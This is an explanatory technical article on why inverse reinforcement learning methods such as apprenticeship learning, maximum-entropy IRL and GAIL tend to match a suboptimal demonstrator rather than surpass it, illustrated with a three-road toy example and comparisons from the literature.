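# Why inverse reinforcement learning tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

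## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and what it means to beat the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from demonstrations, which are records of a person or program doing a task, and infers a reward function from them. A learner then trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Researchers have since used IRL to predict taxi drivers' behaviour and plan the footsteps of four-legged robots.

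The second stage, training on the inferred reward, could let a learner outperform the demonstrator in a way that plain copying does not. If a demonstrator has the right goal but pursues it clumsily, a learner with the same goal and better execution should do the task better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) accepts that this should work in principle but reports that existing IRL algorithms fail to do it. The demonstrator ceiling is the tendency of these algorithms to produce learners that are about as good as the demonstrator, or worse.

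### The task as a decision problem

IRL researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The process also has a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The return of one episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the episodes it produces:

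$$J(\pi \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The true reward, $R^*$, is the standard by which we judge performance, and the learner does not see it. The learned reward, $\hat R$, is what IRL infers from the data. The ceiling concerns performance under $R^*$, which can be bad even when the learner does very well under $\hat R$.

A very small example will serve throughout. A driver chooses once among three roads: a good one with true reward 1, a middling one with true reward 0 and a bad one with true reward −1. Over many trips the driver takes them in the proportions 4:2:1. The driver's expected return is therefore

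$$\tfrac{4}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0) + \tfrac{1}{7}(-1) = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

A learner that always takes the good road earns the best possible return, 1. The driver's mistakes follow a pattern, since the driver takes a road half as often for each one-unit drop in its reward. This makes the driver Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βv), where v is the action's value and β is a constant, here ln 2.

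With more than a handful of states, a separate reward for each becomes unwieldy, and researchers usually build the reward from features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ lists their weights, then the reward is

$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$$

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

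$$\Phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The weights are the same at every time step, so they factor out of the sum, giving $J(\pi \mid R) = w^\top \Phi_\pi$. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal returns for any weights.

The occupancy measure is a finer description of behaviour. It records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

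$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

For a reward that depends on states and actions, the expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all pairs. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the action probabilities. Feature expectations are coarser, so different policies can share them. The driver's occupancy measure is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the good, middling and bad roads, and no other policy has it. If the only feature is a road-quality score of 1, 0 or −1, the driver's feature expectation is 3/7. Someone who takes the good road three times in seven and the middling road otherwise has the same feature expectation, and therefore the same expected return under any reward proportional to the score.

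### Copying the actions, or inferring the reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, without using a reward. Its well-known weakness is that small errors carry the learner into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to learn from and makes further errors. Ho and Ermon observe that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with a great deal of data. They say IRL largely avoids this problem because it scores whole trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) against each other instead of fitting one step at a time.

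Compounding error pushes a clone below the demonstrator, and better data collection can reduce it. Eliminating the error would only bring the clone up to the demonstrator's level. A perfect clone of the driver takes the three roads in the proportions 4:2:1 and earns 3/7, like the driver. A clone that always took the driver's most frequent road would earn 1, but only because this driver happens to favour the good road, which the copying objective does not check. If the driver habitually took the bad road, the same shortcut would earn −1.

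IRL learns a reward function from the demonstrations and uses it to train a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how most algorithms alternate between two steps. They adjust the reward's weights to better account for the demonstrations, then adjust the policy to collect more of that reward, and repeat until neither changes much. The book gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. A policy cloned from those routes learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction missing from the examples. An IRL learner could infer that the demonstrator prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could apply that preference on streets the demonstrator never used.

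Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its first full mathematical treatment. They wanted to acquire skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They argued for inferring a reward rather than a policy because the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task, a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A driving policy must cover every situation on the road, whereas a reward can be a short list of weights on safety, speed and legality that still applies when the car or the streets change. Inferring those weights from human driving avoids the difficulty of setting them by hand, which requires someone to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

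In the three-road example, a learner that maximises the learned reward will always take the good road if that reward ranks it highest, by any margin. It will then earn 1, more than twice the driver's 3/7. Learned rewards of 10, 3 and 2 would work as well as the true values of 1, 0 and −1. The method can therefore beat the driver with far less than a perfect copy of the driver's values, which makes its usual failure to do so more puzzling.

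### When a policy is optimal, and why zero passes the test

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, and asked which reward functions make that demonstrator's policy optimal. Take a finite set of states, and let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions and $P_a$ the matrix under some alternative $a$. The derivation is short, and Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts it from the standard condition for optimality: in each state, the chosen action must lead to at least as much future value as any other. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

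$$P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$$

where $V$ lists the value of each state, meaning the expected return from there onwards, and the sign $\succeq$ requires the inequality to hold in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, or $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ and substituting gives Ng and Russell's condition. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action $a$,

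$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

If every entry of $R$ is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any demonstrator, whichever actions $a_1$ stands for. A reward of 5 in every state also passes, because every action then leads to the same value. All behaviour is optimal under such a reward, so a learner trained on it has no basis for choosing the good road over the bad one. If it chose at random among the three roads, it would earn an average true reward of 0, less than the driver it was meant to learn from.

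Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, while others call it reward ambiguity. It extends well beyond the all-zero case. For a second driver, who always takes the good road, the condition requires only that the good road's reward be at least as high as those of the other two roads. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 satisfy it, and so do 1, −1 and 0.

Ng and Russell proposed two rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates. One prefers the reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best action by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of rewards. The other adds a penalty on large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. For the second driver, with a cap of 1, the margin rule assigns 1, −1 and −1 to the good, middling and bad roads, and a moderate penalty changes this to 1, 0 and 0. Both answers get the good road right, but neither separates the middling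 road from the bad one, because that driver's behaviour contains no information about the difference.

The original driver, who takes all three roads, is a harder case. This behaviour is optimal only if the roads are exactly equal in reward, so an algorithm that assumed perfect behaviour would have to conclude that the driver does not care which road to take. To learn anything useful from such data, an IRL method needs an error model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour differs from the best behaviour under the true reward. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

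### Three yardsticks

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always use the same one. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define two of them exactly. Given a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, a learner's policy $\hat\pi$ beats the average demonstration if

$$J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) > \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} J(\tau \mid R^*)$$

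where $J(\tau \mid R^*)$ is the true return of the single demonstration $\tau$. It beats the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the largest return in the set. The remaining yardstick is the expected return of the demonstrator's own policy, $J(\pi_D \mid R^*)$. The average demonstration is an estimate of that quantity, and with few demonstrations it can be a poor one. Here are three records that the same driver might leave:

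| Trips on record | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Driver's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 2 middling, 1 bad | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 middling, 1 bad | −0.33 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 good | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |

A learner that reproduces the driver's policy exactly beats both the average and the best demonstration in the second record, though it is no better than the driver. In the third record, a learner with an expected return of 0.9 would fall short of both the average and the best demonstration, even though its expected return is more than double the driver's. Four good trips in a row are not especially rare, since this driver produces them about 11% of the time.

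The best demonstration is the harder target to beat, and luck inflates it. Adding more demonstrations can only raise the maximum, even if the demonstrator never improves. In a random environment, the best demonstration may score higher than any policy's expected return. If a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on a fair coin toss, the best of ten attempts will almost certainly score 1, but no policy can expect more than 0.5. Failing to beat the best demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a learner is stuck at the demonstrator's level. Beating it by a wide margin is strong evidence that the learner has surpassed the demonstrator, at least on long tasks, where even the best recorded attempt usually contains mistakes.

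The ceiling claim, stated with the fairest of these yardsticks, is that a learner trained by IRL usually ends with

$$J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) \le J(\pi_D \mid R^*)$$

or exceeds the right-hand side only slightly. Experiments mostly test it against the average demonstration, since the demonstrator's expected return is seldom known exactly. The claim describes a tendency; no theorem covers every possible IRL method. Brown, Goo and Niekum write that the demonstrator's performance "typically" bounds the learner's, and the earlier paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues speaks of an inability to outperform the demonstrator "significantly". For imitation learning as a whole the limit is hardly a surprise. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that such methods generally do not aim to outdo the demonstrator, because their purpose is to reproduce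 behaviour. Of IRL, however, the same survey says that training on the recovered reward can bring similar "or even superior" performance. It is this promise that needs reconciling with the results.

If the demonstrator is already optimal, the ceiling doesn't limit the learner's return in the original environment. But the learner can do worse than the demonstrator when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, stress that rewards which explain the same behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. Suppose the good road closes. The second driver, who always took it, would switch to the middling road and earn 0. A learner with the margin rule's rewards of 1, −1 and −1 would rate the two remaining roads equally. If it picked between them at random, it would earn −0.5 on average.

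### Three explanations

There are three possible reasons why a learner that could earn 1 so often settles near 3/7. The first is that training pushes the learner to resemble the demonstrator and uses the reward only as a means to that end. For example, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, promise performance close to the demonstrator's even if their algorithm never recovers the true reward. The second is that the data are ambiguous, because a trip down the bad road looks the same on record whether the driver made a mistake or likes the view. The third is that the learner assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator's errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every IRL algorithm has to assume some relation between reward and behaviour, and that the real relation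 in humans is very complex.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the objective is the problem, changing it should improve the learner on the same demonstrations. If the error model is the problem, the same demonstrations should also be enough, provided the model describes the driver's mistakes correctly. If the data are the problem, no algorithm can reliably outperform the driver without more information. That information might need to be a ranking of the trips from worst to best, records of other drivers with different failings, or something else.

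## The objective as the cause: rewards fitted to make the demonstrator look optimal

Brown and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the fact that IRL algorithms usually search for a reward under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal. Such a reward "justifies" what the demonstrator did, but the learner needs a reward that captures what the demonstrator was trying to do and did badly. The three-road driver takes the bad road one trip in seven. An algorithm that fits a reward to justify that trip will assign the bad road some merit, and a learner trained on that reward will keep taking it. Brown and colleagues extend the argument to maximum-entropy IRL, a popular variant that tolerates occasional mistakes. They write that its performance is also "explicitly tied to the performance of the demonstrator".

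The claim that the objective causes this limit is mathematical, so we can test how far it holds by working through the algorithms. Three influential ones, from 2004, 2008 and 2016, use quite different methods, but all of them train towards the demonstrator's own behaviour.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng did not require a perfect demonstrator. They assumed only that the demonstrator was trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a reward made of known features with unknown weights $w^*$. Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

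1. Start the collection with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Look for weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy in the collection by the widest possible margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w^\top\phi$, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

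In symbols, the margin in step 2 is

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\ \min_j\ w^\top\left(\Phi_{\pi_D} - \Phi_{\pi_j}\right)$$

where $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_j$ runs over the collection. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The number of demonstrations it needs grows at a similar rate.

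The loop produces a collection of policies, but the learner needs a single one. A person can test the policies and keep one that looks acceptable. Alternatively, the computer can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the demonstrator's. With a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each episode, using fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end.

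Suppose the only feature in the three-road example is the road-quality score of 1, 0 or −1. The driver's feature expectation is then 3/7, and $w$ is a single number between −1 and 1. If the collection starts with the policy of always taking the bad road, which scores −1, the driver's margin over it is largest at $w = 1$, where it is 10/7. The best policy for $w = 1$ is to always take the good road, so the algorithm adds that policy to the collection. No weight now puts the driver ahead of both policies, because the good-road policy beats the driver when $w$ is positive and the bad-road policy does when $w$ is negative. The largest margin is 0, at $w = 0$, so the algorithm stops.

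At this point the collection contains a policy that earns 1, the best possible return. The mixing step then aims for 3/7, and reaches it by following the good-road policy with probability 5/7 and the bad-road policy with probability 2/7:

$$\tfrac{5}{7}(1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(-1) = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

After one round of training, the algorithm had a policy that drove perfectly, but it then mixed that policy with the worst one available until the return fell to the demonstrator's level.

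If the collection starts with the good-road policy instead, the driver scores higher than that policy only when the weight is negative. The algorithm therefore sets $w = -1$, trains a policy that always takes the bad road, and ends with the same mixture. Step 2 chooses weights based on how the learner still differs from the demonstrator. These weights need not resemble what the demonstrator wants, because the algorithm's guarantee depends only on matching the demonstrator.

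A person choosing from the collection could do better than the mixture. When the loop stops, every $w$ of length at most 1 satisfies

$$w^\top\Phi_{\pi_i} \ge w^\top\Phi_{\pi_D} - \varepsilon$$

for at least one policy $\pi_i$ in the collection. The true weights are among those $w$, so some policy in the collection is at least as good as the demonstrator, to within $\varepsilon$, and the inequality puts no limit on how much better it may be. But whoever picks that policy out has to recognise good driving, which takes some knowledge of the true reward beyond what the demonstrations supplied. Left to itself, the algorithm mixes.

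### A floor and a ceiling in one inequality

Let $\pi$ be the mixture, with feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Since return is a weighted sum of feature expectations, the difference in true return between learner and demonstrator is

$$\left|w^{*\top}\Phi_\pi - w^{*\top}\Phi_{\pi_D}\right| = \left|w^{*\top}(\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi_D})\right| \le \|w^*\|_2\,\|\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi_D}\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

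The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second uses the fact that $w^*$ has length at most 1. Opening up the absolute value gives

$$J(\pi_D \mid R^*) - \varepsilon \;\le\; J(\pi \mid R^*) \;\le\; J(\pi_D \mid R^*) + \varepsilon$$

Abbeel and Ng state only the left half in their main theorem, that the learner will not do much worse than the demonstrator, but their proof establishes both halves. In 2007 Syed and Schapire drew attention to the right half in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noting that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator, "but also almost as badly". More demonstrations and more rounds allow a smaller $\varepsilon$, which raises the lower bound on the learner's performance and lowers the upper bound. In the limit the two bounds meet, which is the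 exact case that *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out.

The bound's only condition is that the features capture everything the true reward depends on. Suppose the bad road's true reward is −5, much worse than its score indicates. The driver then earns −1/7 on average, while the mixture, which takes the bad road twice as often, earns −5/7. A different error in the features could favour the mixture. If the middling road's true reward were −2 and the other two roads kept their original rewards, the driver would again earn −1/7, but the mixture, which never takes the middling road, would earn 3/7. A matching learner can therefore beat the demonstrator when the features are incomplete, but only by luck, because nothing in the training steers it towards the better outcome.

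Abbeel and Ng's experiments could not have revealed the ceiling. In a test on a 128 by 128 grid, the demonstrator was already optimal, so the learner could not surpass it. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style whose aim was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. From the nasty demonstration, it produced a reward with a positive weight on collisions, and the learner scored 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117. The simulator had no true reward, and the researchers judged success by how closely the learner resembled the demonstrator. That was reasonable for deliberate styles, but the same procedure would also put a positive weight on collisions that a clumsy driver caused by accident.

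### Maximum-entropy IRL

Matching feature expectations doesn't settle how the learner should behave. The driver's own policy takes the roads in the proportions 4:2:1, while Abbeel and Ng's mixture takes only the good and bad ones, and both have a feature expectation of 3/7. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly. In an environment without chance events, it has the form

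$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^\top f_\tau}}{Z(w)}$$

where $f_\tau$ lists the feature totals along the trajectory $\tau$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a trajectory exponentially more likely.

The algorithm then finds the weights that make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is $w^\top f_\tau - \log Z(w)$. Differentiating the first term gives the features of the demonstration, and differentiating the second gives the average features of trajectories drawn from the model. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

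$$\nabla_w = \bar f_D - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[f_\tau\right]$$

The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature total minus the learner's, so it reaches zero, and training stops, when the two totals are equal.

In the three-road example, $w = 0$ makes the roads equally likely. The learner earns 0 and the gradient is 3/7, so the weight goes up. At $w = 1$ the learner favours the good road more strongly than the driver does and earns about 0.58. The gradient is now 0.43 − 0.58 = −0.15, so training lowers the weight even though the learner is outperforming the driver. The weight settles at $w = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, where the learner takes the roads in the proportions 4:2:1 and earns 3/7. The learned reward ranks the roads correctly, and a learner that maximised it would always take the good one, but the maximum-entropy policy sometimes takes the others.

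Ziebart and colleagues present the matching as a strength. They write that, at the best weights, the learner performs as well as the demonstrated behaviour whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. This suited their purpose of predicting taxi drivers' routes. They collected GPS records from 25 taxis in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the city as a network of over 300,000 road segments. They tested the model on 7,403 trips held out of training and measured how much of its most likely route overlapped with the driver's, so choosing a better route than the driver's would have lowered its score. The routes shared 78.8% of their distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers simply take the fastest route.

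The published procedure does not always match the demonstrator's feature expectations as intended. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the procedure miscalculates the learner's feature expectations in some environments, such as one where every action leads to every state with equal probability but the states differ in reward. This error is in the calculation and does not change the objective. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the method in 2026 as a search for a maximum-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations.

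### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out when a learner runs IRL and then reinforcement learning, without restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features. They work with a cost $c$, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Their IRL step chooses the cost that maximises

$$-\psi(c) + \left(\min_\pi -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[c(s,a)]$$

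The bracketed term is the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve, after a bonus $H(\pi)$ for acting unpredictably. The last term subtracts the demonstrator's cost. The maximisation therefore favours a cost function that assigns low cost to the demonstrator and high cost to every other policy, which is close to what Brown and colleagues mean by justifying the demonstrations. The regulariser $\psi$ penalises some cost functions to prevent overfitting.

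Ho and Ermon then proved that training a policy on this cost gives

$$\mathrm{RL} \circ \mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_D) = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_D})$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the cost, only the entropy bonus and a penalty on the gap between the learner's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. The penalty function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, so $\psi^*(x)$ is the largest value of $c^\top x - \psi(c)$ over all costs $c$. If $\psi$ is constant, so that every cost function is equally acceptable, then any gap lets $c^\top x$ grow without limit. The penalty is therefore infinite unless the gap is zero, and the learner must reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly.

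Their proof considers the problem of finding the most random policy that satisfies $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_{\pi_D}(s,a)$ for every state and action. The standard method assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, and the learned costs are those multipliers. Under these costs, the learner can't improve its objective by departing from the demonstrator, even in a way that would do the task better.

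Equal occupancy measures tie the learner more tightly than equal feature expectations do. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under every reward that depends on states and actions, whether or not anyone has chosen the right features. If the match is only approximate, the difference in true return is at most

$$\max_{s,a}|R^*(s,a)| \cdot \sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_D}(s,a)\right|$$

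and this limit again works in both directions.

Exact matching is impractical with a finite set of demonstrations, because it would forbid every action that happens to be missing from the records. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), softens it. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy then trains to make the two harder to tell apart, and the steps alternate. With the best possible discriminator, this amounts to solving

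$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_D}) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon set it to zero in all but one of their nine test tasks, which left pure matching.

Suppose a GAIL learner on the three roads learns to take the good road every time. The driver takes that road on only 4/7 of trips, so the best discriminator gives a good-road trip a probability of 1/(1 + 4/7) = 7/11 of being the learner's. For the other two roads the probability is zero, since only the driver uses them. The learner's cost is the logarithm of this probability, about −0.45 for the good road and minus infinity for the others, so the next training step pushes the learner towards the worse roads. Training settles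 only when the discriminator can do no better than guess on all three roads, which happens when the learner takes them in the ratio 4:2:1, as the driver does, for a return of 3/7.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar result for adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL that does produce a usable reward. At the method's optimum, the reward equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, and a learner trained to optimality on that reward behaves just like the demonstrator. For the driver, the rewards of the three roads are ln 2 apart, the same spacing as in maximum-entropy IRL.

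*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) observes that most proposed solutions turn IRL into a problem of matching distributions, and cites Abbeel and Ng, maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL as examples. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL in the same terms. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) treats GAIL, maximum-entropy IRL and behavioural cloning as games in which the learner minimises its worst-case divergence from the demonstrator. The accompanying theory limits how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator. The shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length for cloning, but only in proportion to the length for methods that practise in the environment. Swamy's stated goal is for the learner to match the demonstrator's performance, so these algorithms are designed to reach the demonstrator's level, not to exceed it.

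### Justifying and matching are different things

The derivations so far all rest on matching. Brown and colleagues put their case in terms of justification, and a reward that justifies the demonstrations does not by itself produce a ceiling. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the learned reward $\hat R$, and the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal too, then

$$J(\hat\pi \mid \hat R) = J(\pi_D \mid \hat R)$$

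This equation concerns the learned reward. It doesn't constrain what either policy earns under $R^*$.

Consider a driver who always takes the middling road and so has a true return of 0. All four of the following rewards make that driver optimal:

| Learned reward (good, middling, bad) | Roads the learner may take | Average true return if it chooses among them at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | middling | 0 |
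| 1, 1, 0 | good, middling | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | middling, bad | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | any | 0 |

Only the reward of 0, 1 and 0 forces the learner to copy the driver. Under the reward of 1, 1 and 0, the learner does better than the driver on average, even though the driver's demonstrations are optimal under that reward. The all-zero reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it doesn't constrain the learner at all.

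Their argument can be repaired by requiring the demonstrator's policy to be the only optimal one. A learner that finds the optimum must then copy the demonstrator. Many IRL algorithms push in this direction, including Ng and Russell's margin rule, and Ho and Ermon define IRL as the search for a cost that makes the demonstrator uniquely optimal. No ordinary reward can do this for a driver who takes three roads in the proportions 4:2:1, because that mix is optimal only when the roads are equally good, and then every other mix is optimal too. The entropy bonus rewards unpredictability itself, so it can make a varied policy the only optimal one, and finding a reward that justifies the demonstrations is then equivalent to matching them.

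Zhou and Li draw the line between the two rewards with the notion of regret, the gap between the best achievable return and a policy's own:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi' \mid R) - J(\pi \mid R)$$

A learner can have no regret under the learned reward but high regret under the true one. The three-road driver's regret under the true reward is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, and a learner that matches the driver has the same regret. Zhou and Li propose collecting a set of rewards under which the demonstrator does well but is not necessarily optimal, then training a policy to minimize its worst regret across the set. They report better results than other imitation methods when demonstrations are few or the environment changes. Their theory aims for a policy that is acceptable for the task, but the demonstrator's own policy can qualify, so the theory does not prove that the learner will outperform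 the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also drops the assumption of optimality, by letting each demonstrator fall short of the optimum by a stated amount.

### What changes when the learner knows which features are good

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, show that matching can arise from a goal that sounds much more ambitious. Suppose the learner wants to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in some class $W$. Its worst-case advantage is

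$$\min_{w \in W}\; w^\top(\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi_D})$$

and it looks for the policy that makes this as large as possible. In Abbeel and Ng's setting, $W$ contains all weights of length at most 1. Whenever it contains $w$, it also contains $-w$. Doing at least as well under $w$ means collecting no less of some combination of features, and doing at least as well under $-w$ means collecting no more of it. Together they require equality. The worst-case advantage comes to $-\|\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi_D}\|_2$, and the best possible value is zero, which the learner gets by matching.

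Syed and Schapire changed the class of reward functions. They assumed that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, but not how much each feature matters. Bad features can be negated so that more of every feature is better. The weights are then at least zero, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1.

Take a demonstrator with feature expectations (0.5, 0.5) and suppose that some policy can reach (0.7, 0.6). Both features are good. The gain from switching to this policy is

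$$0.2\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 = 0.1 + 0.1\,w_1$$

because $w_2 = 1 - w_1$. The learner gains at least 0.1 whatever the weights, and as much as 0.2 if only the first feature counts. An algorithm that matches feature expectations would turn this policy down in favour of one at (0.5, 0.5). Under Abbeel and Ng's assumptions it would be right to do so, since the features might be harmful, and the policy could then cost the learner up to $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.22$.

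Syed and Schapire describe the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator, and an opponent chooses the weights to minimise it. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_{w}\; w^\top(\Phi_\pi - \Phi_{\pi_D})$$

This is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. Once the weights are fixed, the learner can play the best policy for those weights, which by definition does at least as well as the demonstrator. The resulting guarantee is

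$$J(\pi \mid R^*) \ge J(\pi_D \mid R^*) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with no matching upper limit. Brown and colleagues describe this as a proof that the learner will outperform the demonstrator, which is slightly too strong, because $v^*$ can be zero. It is positive only if some policy or mixture collects more of every feature than the demonstrator does. A demonstrator who already makes an efficient trade-off, so that more of one feature always means less of another, leaves no guaranteed gain.

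The algorithm that solves the game resembles Abbeel and Ng's. It starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. After many rounds it returns an even mixture of all the policies. It needs fewer rounds than Abbeel and Ng's method, and the mixing does no harm here because the mixture isn't chosen to match the demonstrator's feature expectations.

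Syed and Schapire tried both algorithms in a toy driving game with a three-lane highway and random traffic. The features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying off the grass. One demonstrator always drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran their own algorithm without a demonstrator, in which case it searches for the policy with the best worst-case return.

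| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

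Abbeel and Ng's learner reproduced each demonstrator's faults to the last recorded digit. Syed and Schapire's learner had fewer than half the fast demonstrator's collisions at the same speed, and it avoided the bad demonstrator's habits entirely. The game is small and its three features were easy to label as good or bad, but within those limits the comparison is fair because both algorithms were trained on the same driving.

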